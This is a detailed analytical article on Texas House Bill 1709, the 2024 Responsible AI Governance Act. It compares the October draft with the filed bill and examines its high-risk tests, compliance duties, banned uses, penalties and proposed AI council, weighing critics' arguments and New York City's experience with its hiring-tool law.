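# Texas House Bill 1709: the original Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of December 2024

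## How the bill came about: the October 2024 draft and the December filing

Texas House Bill 1709 (HB 1709), the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, was a bill to regulate the use of AI by companies and state agencies in Texas. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, filed it on 23 December 2024. It would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that strongly influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. It would also have banned several uses of AI and set up a state AI council.

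HB 1709 never became law. In March 2025 Capriglione filed a second bill under the same name, HB 149, which left out many of the duties on private companies, according to MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025). BillTrack50's *TX HB1709* (2024), an entry in a database of state bills, lists HB 1709 as dead on 2 June 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on 22 June, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Both bills and the earlier draft are called TRAIGA, so using the bill numbers avoids confusion.

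### Capriglione's consultation

The Texas Legislature considers bills only in odd-numbered years, from January to about June, so the work on a 2025 bill was done in 2024. Capriglione had written the state's consumer privacy law, the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act. He also co-chaired the state's AI Advisory Council with Senator Tan Parker. The Texas Senate's *Texas AI Advisory Council Advances AI Governance* (2024) describes the council as overseeing state agencies' use of AI.

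Other governments were also considering AI laws in 2024. The European Union adopted its AI Act, and in May Colorado became the first US state to enact a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models.

Capriglione issued a request for information on 22 January 2024 and received 47 responses by the March deadline, from businesses, trade associations, consumer groups, non-profits and academics. *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (Capriglione 2024), a set of slides for a meeting on 14 May, summarised them. The respondents broadly agreed that rules should cover only high-risk applications, that a single agency should enforce them, and that consumers should have no right to sue. They disagreed about which uses count as high-risk and who should bear the cost of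 compliance. Capriglione argued for acting because Congress would not, and because without one comprehensive state law there would be a patchwork of smaller bills and local rules.

The slides listed a first draft for the summer and a filed bill for November, but both came late. Capriglione released the draft on 28 October 2024. Its covering letter, reproduced in TCJL's *AI*, a web page of the business group Texas Civil Justice League, credited "over 300 industry experts, legislators, and dedicated staff" and gave stakeholders three weeks to comment. In November Capriglione told a panel that "it's hard to come up with a bill that everybody likes", according to Texas Scorecard.

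### Regulating AI by its use

SB 1047 had based its duties on how much a developer spent on training a model, while the Texas texts based most of theirs on how an AI system was used. A language model that helped a bank's staff write emails would have carried no special duties, but the same model could have carried many once the bank relied on it to rank loan applicants. Under both texts, a decision about a loan is a "consequential decision", meaning one with a material or legal effect on a person's access to, cost of or terms for things such as a job, housing, credit or health care. An AI system that played a large enough part in such a decision was "high-risk".

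Three parties had duties: the developer, who builds or substantially modifies a system; the distributor, who makes it available on the market; and the deployer, who uses it. If a software firm trains a program to rank job applicants, a cloud company sells access to it, and an employer buys that access, they are the developer, distributor and deployer respectively. All three owed consumers "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which required them to do what a prudent party would do about risks it knows of or should foresee.

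The risk was algorithmic discrimination. A program that ranks job applicants lower for gaps in employment may reject more women than men, even though nobody programmed it to consider sex. Under the legal theory of disparate impact, such a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, without proof that anyone intended them. The October draft included this theory in its definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered unlawful "differential treatment or impact".

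Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made this a main objection in an October essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote that a plaintiff would only have to show that an algorithm affected a protected group differently. That overstates the definition, which covered only treatment or impact that already violated state or federal law. But he also had a practical worry that did not depend on this reading. If one business used a system in a discriminatory way, the developer could be forced to withdraw it everywhere until someone fixed the problem.

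HB 1709 replaced the phrase with "unlawful discrimination". In Hyperdimensional's *Texas Plows Ahead*, published in early January 2025, Ball welcomed the edit but doubted that it changed much, since courts already accept disparate impact claims. He added that the bill's paperwork made little sense without the disparate impact theory, because a company that only had to avoid deliberate discrimination would gain nothing by documenting, for each system, that it was not doing so.

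Critics also made a more general case against regulating AI by use. Ball argued that it makes government preoccupied with documenting and assessing uses of AI, whether or not that is useful. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) that the bill banned social scoring by AI but let companies do the same scoring by other means. He wanted laws against the harmful act, whatever the tool. The strength of his argument depends largely on whether such laws catch discrimination by software after the fact. A rejected applicant rarely sees how a program ranked other applicants, which is the best argument for making companies look for bias beforehand.

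### The October draft

The October draft, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, was 41 pages long and set a low threshold for classifying an AI system as high-risk. A system qualified if it made a consequential decision or was a "contributing factor" in one, and a contributing factor could be anything intended for consideration "solely or with other criteria". An AI-generated credit score would have counted even if a landlord considered it alongside nine other items. The law firm Covington noted that Colorado's law required a "substantial factor" and that the Texas list of consequential decisions was longer and included transportation and electricity.

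The draft exempted calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and other everyday software unless they contributed to a consequential decision. Ball gave the example of a spreadsheet of job applicants, which would arguably have lost the exemption.

Deployers had to complete an impact assessment twice a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment was a written review of the system's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination. Deployers also had to assign people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" to oversee the decisions. A deployer that learned a system had discriminated, or was likely to, had ten days to notify the authorities and the affected consumers.

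A separate part of the draft banned some systems, high-risk or not, including any that "infers, or is capable of inferring, the emotions of a natural person" without that person's express consent, "regardless of the intended use or purpose". Consumers could sue a developer or deployer that violated one of these bans with respect to them. A court could declare their rights, order the company to stop, and award costs and attorney's fees, but not damages. The draft let such suits go ahead even if another court had held the law unconstitutional, unless that ruling bound the court hearing the case.

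### The GPT-4o argument

Ball's most quoted point was that this wording would outlaw GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, which handled text, images and speech. He based the argument on two clauses.

One clause banned inferring emotions. Any language model can infer the mood of a text, and GPT-4o could also infer emotions from a face or tone of voice. The draft banned the capability, regardless of the purpose for which OpenAI had built the model. The other clause banned systems "capable of inferring or interpreting" a person's race, sex, political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs from biometric identifiers. Ball reasoned that a voice chat is a recording, that the Federal Trade Commission treats voice recordings as biometric, and that GPT-4o could tell from one that he was a man. He thought this result was unintended.

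In the October text, the emotion clause gives Ball's argument its strongest support. OpenAI could have asked its users for consent, but a user can upload a photograph of someone who has not consented, and the model can read emotion in that face too. The biometric clause gives weaker support. The draft left "biometric identifier" undefined, while HB 1709 later defined it as a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint or record of hand or face geometry. Whether an ordinary recording is a voiceprint is debatable. Ball also imagined a recording in which he declares himself a communist, but there the model would learn his politics from his words, not his voice.

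Ball's reading was the natural one, at least for the emotion clause, and a company's lawyers could not have ignored it. A defender of the draft could also reply that an AI system had to be capable of "learning and adapting behavior" by analysing how its earlier actions had affected its environment. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training arguably doesn't do this, and Ball himself remarked that on some readings the definition covered very few systems. But the same draft placed record-keeping duties on developers of generative AI, so it is hard to believe that Capriglione meant to leave out language models.

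Ball's argument about GPT-4o fails against the filed text. Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the official text of HB 1709, has no emotion clause. Its biometric clause covers only systems developed or deployed "with the specific purpose" of inferring sensitive attributes, and OpenAI did not build GPT-4o for that. The filed text kept one ban based on capability, covering systems that can produce certain unlawful sexual images, but Ball had not relied on it. In his January essay, he is just as hostile to the bill but does not repeat the GPT-4o claim.

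Other accounts did not reflect the changes from the October draft. In *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, published in Fortune on 8 January 2025, Meyer (2025) reported critics' warning that HB 1709 could outlaw models like GPT-4o. Texas Scorecard's earlier report on the filing listed inferring emotions without consent among the bill's bans, and its list matches Covington's summary of the October draft item for item. Roberts quoted the filed bill's new definitions accurately but still counted emotion recognition among its bans, as did Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas*, a commentary published after an AI summit in France in February.

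### What changed before filing

The table sets the main provisions of the two texts side by side.

| Subject | October draft | HB 1709 as filed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for "high-risk" | "Contributing factor" in a consequential decision | "Substantial factor", weighed more heavily than any other |
| Decisions covered | List includes food, water, electricity and surveillance | Food and surveillance gone; "residential utility services" replaces water and electricity; "constitutionally protected services or products" added |
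| Who counts as a consumer | Any Texas resident | A resident acting in an individual or household context, not a commercial or employment one |
| Impact assessments | Twice a year and after substantial modifications | Once a year and after substantial modifications |
| Human oversight | Deployer must assign competent, trained people | No such duty |
| Notice of discrimination | Within ten days, if it has happened or is likely | As soon as practicable, if it has happened |
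| Inferring emotions | Ban on systems capable of it, absent express consent | No clause |
| Inferring sensitive attributes from biometrics | Ban on systems capable of it | Ban on systems with that specific purpose |
| Lawsuits by consumers | Allowed over banned uses, without damages | None |

Most of these edits narrowed the bill, and several brought it back towards the framework of May 2024. In May Capriglione had proposed to cover systems that were a "controlling factor" in a decision, to ban emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, and to give consumers no right to sue. The October draft was stricter on all three points. HB 1709 then removed consumers' right to sue, raised the threshold for coverage, and was looser on emotion recognition than the May framework. Capriglione also made changes that did not favour business, raising the fines steeply and rewriting the mandate of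 the proposed AI council.

According to TCJL, every business group that commented on the draft had asked him to remove the right to sue. TCJL was pleased with that change and disappointed with most of the rest. The October draft already contained a right of appeal and a right to an explanation of the system's part in the decision. HB 1709 kept both, though TCJL described a consumer's right to "appeal" a decision to the deployer as a replacement for the lawsuits.

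Some legal commentary from early 2025 describes provisions of the October draft that the filed bill had dropped. Orrick's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), a law-firm summary dated 23 January, a month after the filing, still reports the "contributing factor" threshold, the emotion ban and a private right of action. The error is harder to spot in National Law Review's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and Its Potential Impact on Employers*, an alert by the law firm K&L Gates, because it links to HB 1709 and quotes the filed list of consequential decisions. It then tells employers to prepare for twice-yearly assessments, human oversight and ten-day notices, all of which come from the October draft. Even TCJL, which had noticed that the filed bill no longer allowed private lawsuits, kept the emotion ban and the oversight duty in its synopsis of that bill.

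## Which AI systems the bill covered and what developers and deployers had to do

Most of HB 1709's duties applied only to high-risk systems, and whether a system counted as high-risk depended partly on how much weight a company's staff gave its output. For example, a large retailer might buy a program that scores job applications and ranks the applicants, and its recruiters might use the ranking to choose whom to interview.

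### The tests for a high-risk system

In section 551.001 of the filed text, Capriglione defined an AI system as one that applies machine learning or similar methods to data to do work that usually takes human intelligence or perception. Ball noted in his January essay for Hyperdimensional that this definition covered everything from linear regressions to language models, though he preferred it to the October wording. A hiring program trained on records of past hires qualified, but a fixed rule rejecting anyone without a forklift licence did not, because it involved no trained model.

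The system also had to play a part in a consequential decision. The bill listed 13 fields for such decisions: criminal justice, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, residential utilities, health care, housing, insurance, legal services, transportation, elections, and "constitutionally protected services or products", which TCJL took to mean guns. The retailer's use of the program met this requirement because rejecting a job applicant affects access to employment.

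Finally, the system had to be a "substantial factor" in the decision. This meant that someone had to consider its output when making the decision, the output had to be likely to alter the outcome, and it had to be "weighed more heavily than any other factor". The retailer's ranking would easily have met the first two conditions, so whether it was a substantial factor would have depended on the third.

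If a recruiter reads every application, gives the most weight to experience in a shop and uses the ranking only to choose between similar candidates, the program is not high-risk. It would not be high-risk even if the ranking and experience had equal weight. But if the recruiter opens only the top 50 of 2,000 applications, the program has in effect rejected the other 1,950 people by itself. That makes it the main factor in who gets an interview, even if the interview later decides who gets the job.

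HB 1709 did not specify whether shortlisting job applicants counted as a decision in itself. It probably did, because the bill covered "any decision" with a material effect on access to "an employment opportunity". New York City has regulated hiring tools since 2023. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) settled the same question with an example, in which an employer that uses a tool only to screen résumés at an early stage still needs an audit.

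Two retailers that bought the same program could therefore have had different duties. The software firm could not have known whether it had sold a high-risk system without finding out how its customers' recruiters worked.

### Exemptions

The bill excluded 19 kinds of technology, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, databases and fraud detection, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. This list had very little effect, because systems that did neither were not high-risk anyway. The same applied to the entry for customer-service chatbots with a policy against harmful content. A separate, more useful exclusion covered systems that look for patterns in past decisions, such as a program that checks whether recruiters treated similar applicants differently, provided that they did not change earlier human assessments without sufficient human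 review.

Section 551.002 exempted small businesses, as defined by the US Small Business Administration, so a corner shop could have used the ranking program without meeting the bill's requirements. If the software firm was a small business, it would not have had to give the retailer any documents, but the retailer would still have had to assess the program with whatever information it could get.

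To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer had to let anyone use, modify and share the system, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer also had to make public the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and technical architecture, and take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use the system as a high-risk one without substantial modifications. The exemption did not apply if the system was in high-risk use.

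Ball called this exemption "bordering on nonsensical", because a developer who publishes a language model cannot control what others do with it. He was largely right. The bill did not limit the last condition to the developer's own use, so a developer could have lost the exemption because someone else used the model to rank applicants. Ball's complaint that the bill defined open source in two different ways is weaker, because the requirement to publish weights and architecture was an additional condition rather than a second definition.

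### Whether job applicants were "consumers"

The duty of care, the notices and the right of appeal protected consumers, a term the filed bill defined to exclude anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". Yet employment was one of the listed fields, and the bill defined a consequential decision as one affecting a consumer.

If applying for a job counted as acting in an employment context, the entry for employment would have covered almost nothing. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect, and section 551.101 required them to interpret the chapter broadly. They could have treated an applicant as a private individual looking for work and applied the exclusion only to people acting as employees. The bill would then have protected the retailer's applicants, but perhaps not a cashier whom the same program ranked for promotion.

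Employers' lawyers assumed that the bill covered hiring. Sloustcher and Brown, in *Texas Two-Step*, listed "hiring or other employment matters" among the decisions it covered, and Ball used recruitment as his main example. Their reading is more plausible, but Capriglione could have removed the doubt by adding a sentence about applicants.

### Duties of the developer and distributor

The developer's duty of reasonable care covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". Before supplying the ranking program, the software firm also had to give the retailer a "High-Risk Report" under section 551.003. The report had to describe how to use the program and how not to, its known limitations and risks of discrimination, the kind of data used to train it, and how the firm had checked that data for bias. It also had to recommend principles, processes and staff for the retailer's risk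 policy.

The report had to include measures of accuracy, explainability, transparency, reliability and security drawn from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar content. Capriglione's choice of this framework was odd because the bill also covered programs that only score people.

The firm had 30 days to update the information after a substantial modification. If it used generative AI, it had to keep detailed records of the training data. If it had reason to believe the program did not meet a requirement of the chapter, it had to correct the problem immediately, and withdraw, disable or recall the program where appropriate.

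Another clause required a developer to investigate and write to the attorney general if it knew, or should have known, that a system "presents risks" of algorithmic discrimination. Read literally, the clause would have applied to nearly every developer, because any program that ranks people presents some such risk. But the letter had to describe "the nature of the non-compliance", which suggests that Capriglione meant the clause to cover only systems that already broke the rules.

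A cloud company that sold access to the program was a distributor and did not have to write reports. Section 551.004 required it to take a non-compliant system off the market immediately and inform the developer. Its duty of care was wider than the developer's because it was not limited to intended and contracted uses, even though a cloud company would usually know less about the program than the developer.

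### Duties of the deployer

The retailer, as the deployer, had the most duties. Before using the program, it had to assess the risks of discrimination and adopt a risk management policy, a duty it shared with the developer under section 551.008. The policy had to explain how the company would identify, document and reduce those risks. It could be simpler if the company was smaller or the data less sensitive, and one policy could cover several systems.

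Section 551.006 then required an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. It had to contain, as far as the retailer knew or could reasonably find out:

1. the program's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits;
2. any known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against them;
3. the categories of data going in and the outputs coming out;
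4. the categories of data the retailer had used to customise the program, if any;
5. the measures of its performance and its known limitations;
6. what the retailer did to be transparent, including anything it told consumers;
7. how it monitored the program and what safeguards it provided;
8. its cybersecurity measures and an analysis of likely threats.

The retailer could hire someone else to write the assessment or reuse a similar one prepared for another law. It had to keep its assessments for three years after it last deployed the program, but did not have to publish them.

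Ball predicted that companies using the most advanced language models would constantly rewrite such documents, because developers modify those models almost monthly. This was unlikely, because the bill defined a substantial modification as only a deliberate change that "reasonably increases the risk of algorithmic discrimination". An update that made the program faster would not have counted. The retailer would still have had to find out what each update changed, and would have depended on the software firm to tell it.

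Section 551.005 required the retailer to stop using the program immediately and tell the developer if it had reason to know that the program failed any requirement of the chapter. Read literally, this applied even if the only failure was an overdue impact assessment. If the retailer learned that the program had discriminated, it had to notify the affected consumers and the authorities in writing.

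### When a buyer became a developer

Under section 551.009, a deployer or distributor took on a developer's duties if it put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, or changed the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it became high-risk. For example, a retailer that bought a language model for drafting emails and then used it to rank job applicants would have taken on those duties.

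This rule is hard to reconcile with section 551.006(h), which exempted a developer that was also the deployer from writing an impact assessment unless it supplied the system to an unaffiliated deployer. A large employer would have needed an assessment every year for a ranking program it bought, but none for the same program if it had built it for its own use. The buyer could arguably have become an exempt developer by putting its own name on the program. Both employers would still have had to use reasonable care and have a risk policy, but the exemption would have removed the most detailed check on companies that built systems for their own use.

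### Notice, appeal and the presumption of reasonable care

Section 551.007 required companies to tell consumers that they were dealing with AI, even when this was obvious. The notice had to describe the system's purpose, the decision involved, the factors in that decision and the roles of humans and software in making it. It also had to give the deployer's contact details and state the consumer's right to appeal.

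However, the duty covered only high-risk systems "intended to interact with consumers". A chatbot that interviewed applicants clearly met that description, but the retailer's program, which processed applications in the background, arguably did not. Its applicants might never have learned that an AI system had ranked them, or that they could appeal.

Section 551.108 let consumers appeal a high-risk system's decision if the decision harmed their "health, safety, or fundamental rights". It is debatable whether losing a chance at a job harms a fundamental right. Consumers could also obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bill set no deadline and did not specify who would hear an appeal or whether a human had to reconsider the decision. TCJL thought the clause might be a placeholder and expected dissatisfied consumers to turn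 to the attorney general.

Section 551.106(f) created a rebuttable presumption that a developer, distributor or deployer had used reasonable care if it had complied with Subchapter A, which contained the duties described so far. If the retailer had adopted its policy and completed its assessments as required, the attorney general would have needed evidence that it had still failed to use reasonable care.

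The presumption of reasonable care was circular, because reasonable care was itself one of the duties in Subchapter A. On a literal reading, a company had to show that it had used reasonable care before it could be presumed to have done so. Capriglione presumably meant that the company had to complete the required documents and notices. That reading works for developers and deployers, but distributors had no documents to write, so it is unclear how the presumption would have helped them.

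### Ball's seven hiring uses

Ball argued that the bill remained "far too expansive" despite the narrower definition of a substantial factor. He listed seven routine uses of AI in hiring, assumed that each involved a different system from a different developer, and concluded that each would probably need its own impact assessment. The table shows how the bill's tests apply to his list.

| Use of AI | Was it likely to be the heaviest factor in a consequential decision? |
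|---|---|
| Writing a job description | No. Recruiters do not weigh the wording when they choose between applicants |
| Targeting job advertisements | Possibly. The algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, but the platform runs it, so the employer may not be its deployer |
| Screening out bots | Possibly, if it blocks a genuine applicant and nobody checks |
| Filtering applicants | Yes, if recruiters read only the applications that pass |
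| Scheduling interviews | No, unless it drops people who cannot make the time |
| Extracting facts from résumés | Usually not. It supplies facts for someone else to weigh |
| Setting a salary | Yes, if the employer adopts the figure; no, if its budget or a manager's view counts for more |

Two of the seven uses could clearly have been high-risk, and two more arguably could have been. Ball reached seven by treating each algorithm's output as a separate decision. The words "any decision" somewhat support that approach, but the decision still had to significantly affect someone's access to a job or its terms, and choosing an interview time rarely does.

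Ball also left out section 551.006(c), which allowed a single assessment for "a comparable set" of systems. This would have helped a retailer with separate ranking models for cashiers and warehouse staff. It would have helped less in his example, because a program that filters applicants and one that sets salaries do different jobs with different data. A company using all seven would probably have needed two to four assessments a year, which is a real burden but well short of what Ball described.

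### Scherer's objection and the New York evidence

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, largely supported the bill but thought it covered too little. He told Meyer that companies could ignore the law by having a human "rubber-stamp" the algorithm's recommendations, and that this was "exactly what happened" with New York City's law on AI in hiring.

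Under the filed text, the program is still high-risk if a recruiter approves every recommendation without looking, because the recruiter adds no other factor and the ranking still weighs most. To avoid that classification, the retailer would have had to give something else more weight, or claim that it did. That claim would have been hard to disprove, because a recruiter who followed the ranking in nearly every case could still insist that personal judgement came first, and the retailer itself would have decided initially whether the bill applied.

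New York City's Local Law 144 has the same weakness. It requires employers to commission a yearly independent audit that compares a hiring tool's results by sex and race, to publish a summary and to notify candidates. Under the city's rule, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it "more than any other criterion" or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The second condition is nearly identical to HB 1709's third. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that the rule appeared to let employers use a tool without an audit in other circumstances.

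Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers a few months after the law took effect, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits in all, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers argue that their tools fall outside the definition, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

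These numbers are consistent with Scherer's view, but they do not show that employers used people as rubber stamps. Wright and colleagues pointed out that an employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have chosen to keep its results private. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that other employers stopped using the tools.

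Weak enforcement is another explanation. The city relied mainly on complaints and received few. The commissioner of its enforcement agency told the city council that the agency "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). In December 2025 the state comptroller called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The agency never received 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline.

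The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers that this quiet period did not mean low risk. By November 2026 the agency had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget, and algorithmic decision-making was among its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

New York's experience therefore supports Scherer's broader worry about letting companies decide whether a law covers them more than it supports the claim about rubber-stamping. The city's law puts its duties on employers and employment agencies. HB 1709 had the advantage of also covering the firms that build the tools, whose contracts and sales material could have shown how they expected customers to use the tools. But Texas companies would not have had to publish their impact assessments, so outside researchers could not have made even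 the rough counts they made in New York.

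## Banned uses, penalties and the proposed Texas Artificial Intelligence Council

Subchapter B of HB 1709 would have banned six uses of AI. An impact assessment would not have made a banned system lawful, and the bans would have applied even to systems that played no part in decisions about jobs, loans or housing. But the bill's exemptions for small businesses and open-source developers also covered the bans, so a small enough firm could have run a social scoring system without violating the bill.

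### The six bans

The ban on manipulation covered systems that used subliminal or deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique also had to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and be likely to cause significant harm. A lender's chatbot that invented a deadline to push a customer into a ruinous loan would have met all these conditions.

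A related ban covered systems that exploit traits such as age, disability or economic situation to distort people's behaviour in a harmful way. A gambling app that targets people in debt is an example. The filed text lowered the October draft's threshold from "significant harm" to "harm".

The ban on social scoring was the vaguest of the bans. It covered classifying people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics to determine "a social score or similar categorical estimation or valuation". The bill did not define a social score, and the ban applied even if the scoring harmed no one. Read literally, it could have covered the retailer's program for ranking job applicants. Capriglione cannot have meant that, because the bill set out detailed duties for companies that used such programs. A court would probably have limited the ban to general ratings of people's conduct or trustworthiness,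 but a company that rated tenants would have had to guess whether it was breaking the law.

Two bans concerned biometrics. One would have barred companies from identifying a specific person with a system built using biometric identifiers and images gathered from the internet or other public sources. Reason Foundation warned that the bill could apply to banks' biometric fraud checks. Under the filed text, whether it did would have depended on how the supplier had built the system. A bank could have used a face login trained on photographs of volunteers, but arguably not one trained on photographs scraped from the web, even if every customer had agreed to use it.

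The other biometric ban covered systems meant to infer sensitive attributes such as race or sex. Capriglione added mental health diagnoses and "ethnic orientation" to the October list. The ban would have stopped a shop from choosing advertisements with a camera that guessed customers' sex from their faces. It had no exception for health care, so it arguably also covered a medical tool that screened for depression by analysing a patient's voiceprint.

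### Scherer's objection to the ban on sexual images

The remaining ban covered systems that produce, help produce or are "capable of producing" child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Scherer told Meyer that this provision raised free-speech concerns.

The word "capable" causes difficulty because a general image generator that produces lawful pictures might also produce an unlawful one with the right prompt. The ban applied to the whole tool and had no exception for developers who tried to block such prompts. It is debatable whether a system with good filters is still "capable" of producing the images, since users often find ways around filters.

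Many sexual deepfakes are unlawful because the person shown did not consent, which a generator also cannot detect. Reason Foundation's *Texas amends non-consensual sexual deepfake law to include images* describes the Texas offence as knowingly producing or sharing such material. A developer could therefore have violated HB 1709 by offering a tool that nobody had yet used to commit that offence.

Section 551.151 partly addressed Scherer's concern. Under it, the chapter could not be read to impose any requirement that adversely affected people's rights, including free speech. A court could have used it to limit the ban to tools designed for unlawful images, but developers would have had to wait for that ruling. Capriglione could have avoided the problem by writing "with the specific purpose", as he did in the ban on inferring sensitive attributes.

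### From complaint to fine

A rejected applicant who suspected the retailer's ranking program of discrimination could have complained through the attorney general's website. If the attorney general had reasonable cause to believe that the retailer had violated the chapter, the attorney general would have issued a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. The demand could have covered the retailer's risk policy and its impact assessments. Capriglione's October draft mentioned only the policy.

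The bill required the attorney general to give a developer or deployer at least 30 days' written notice before bringing an action, and to identify the provisions allegedly violated. The company could avoid the action by fixing the problem within that time and sending a written statement with supporting documents. It also had to notify the Council and, where feasible, the affected consumer, and change its internal policies if necessary to prevent a repeat.

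If the company did not fix the problem, the attorney general could seek an injunction, recover the state's legal costs and impose fines. The table compares the fines in the two texts.

| Violation | October draft | HB 1709 as filed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty, not cured in time | $5,000 to $10,000 per violation | $50,000 to $100,000 per violation |
| Banned use not cured in time, or any uncurable violation | $40,000 to $100,000 per violation | $80,000 to $200,000 per violation |
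| Continuing to operate in violation | $1,000 to $20,000 a day | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

Between the October draft and the filed bill, Capriglione multiplied the fines for ordinary violations, such as neglected paperwork, by ten but only doubled those for banned uses. As a result, the minimum fine for a banned use was 1.6 times the minimum for an ordinary violation, down from eight times.

The bill did not define "uncurable" or specify who would decide. The retailer could have written an overdue impact assessment within 30 days, but it could not easily have reversed a discriminatory rejection after someone else had taken the job. The October draft already had a penalty for uncurable violations, at half the amount, although TCJL described it as new in the filed bill.

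The licence sanctions were new, as TCJL said. A state agency could suspend or revoke the licence of an individual who violated one of the bans, and impose a penalty of up to $100,000. The bill required 30 days' notice only for the attorney general's actions, so a doctor or insurance agent might have had no chance to fix the problem before an agency sanctioned them.

The fines for banned uses also had a drafting flaw. They applied only to developers and deployers. The bill defined a deployer as someone who deploys a high-risk system, but its definition of high-risk excluded any system that violated a ban. A company whose only AI system was banned was therefore not a deployer, and on a literal reading the attorney general could not have fined it for using that system. The definition of a developer was slightly wider, because it included anyone who substantially or intentionally modified any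 AI system. Courts would probably have rejected the literal reading because it defeated the purpose of the fines, and the attorney general could still have sought an injunction against any "person".

### Ball's estimate of the fines

In his January essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball estimated that an employer using AI for seven routine hiring tasks could face fines of $350,000 to $1.4 million. The lower figure is seven violations at $50,000 each. The upper figure matches 14 violations at $100,000 each, or two per task, such as failing to complete an impact assessment and failing to follow the risk policy. It also matches seven uncurable violations at $200,000 each, but Ball cited the fines for ordinary violations when he introduced the estimate.

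Both figures assume that the employer fixed nothing after the attorney general's notice. Ball's example was an employer that had not written its assessments because it did not know about the law. That employer would have learned about the law from the notice, and would have owed nothing if it had written the assessments and met the other conditions within 30 days.

Probably only two to four of the seven uses required an assessment, so an employer that missed the deadline for those assessments would have owed between $100,000 and $400,000. A second violation for each use would have raised the maximum to $800,000.

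However, Ball left out the daily fines. An employer that continued after being found in violation could have owed up to $40,000 a day, or $1.4 million over 35 days. His estimate was much too high for a careless employer that responded to the notice, but it could have been too low for one that ignored it.

### The Council's members and duties

The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council would have had eight voting and two non-voting members. The governor would have appointed four of the voting members and chosen the chair, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House would have appointed two each. All eight would have had to be members of the public with expertise in a field such as AI, privacy, ethics or risk management. For the non-voting seats, the lieutenant governor would have appointed a senator and the speaker a representative.

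In the October draft, the council had only the eight voting members. When Capriglione added the two legislators, he kept a rule against appointing anyone who held a state or federal office, which, read literally, would have excluded them.

Most of the Council's work would have been advisory. State agencies could have asked for its written opinion on whether their use of AI was lawful and ethical, and on privacy and liability. The Council would also have trained agencies and local governments, looked for gaps in criminal and product liability law, and recommended changes to laws that held back AI development.

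In December Capriglione gave the Council two more political tasks. The first was to investigate regulatory capture, including undue influence by technology companies and disproportionate burdens on smaller innovators. The second was to investigate whether technology companies used tools "designed to censor competitors or users". The bill gave the Council no power to demand documents or testimony for either.

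Ball found both tasks comical. He expected special interests to capture the Council itself. He also predicted that the duty of reasonable care would make AI companies censor their models "to avoid anything that could possibly be deemed offensive", and that the Council would then investigate them for it. His prediction about censorship is weak, because the duty concerned unlawful discrimination by high-risk systems, such as those used in decisions about jobs or loans, rather than offensive speech by chatbots. A cautious developer had more reason to stop its chatbot from ranking job applicants than from expressing controversial opinions.

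### Ball's claim about the Council's power

Ball called the Council "the most powerful AI regulator in America". In *California Hold My Beer*, his Hyperdimensional essay on the October draft, he wrote that the Council's rules would have "the force of law" and could govern nearly every aspect of AI development and use. He based this on section 553.102, which let the Council adopt rules "necessary to administer its duties under this chapter", including "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment" and guidelines for evaluating safety, privacy and fairness.

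However, "this chapter" was chapter 553, which set up the Council and gave it mainly advisory duties. Companies' duties were in chapter 551, which the attorney general enforced. The Council could not fine or sue companies, which only had to send it certain notices. The bill also did not authorise the attorney general to punish a company merely for ignoring the Council's standards. Ball was therefore wrong to list the Council among the bodies that could enforce the law.

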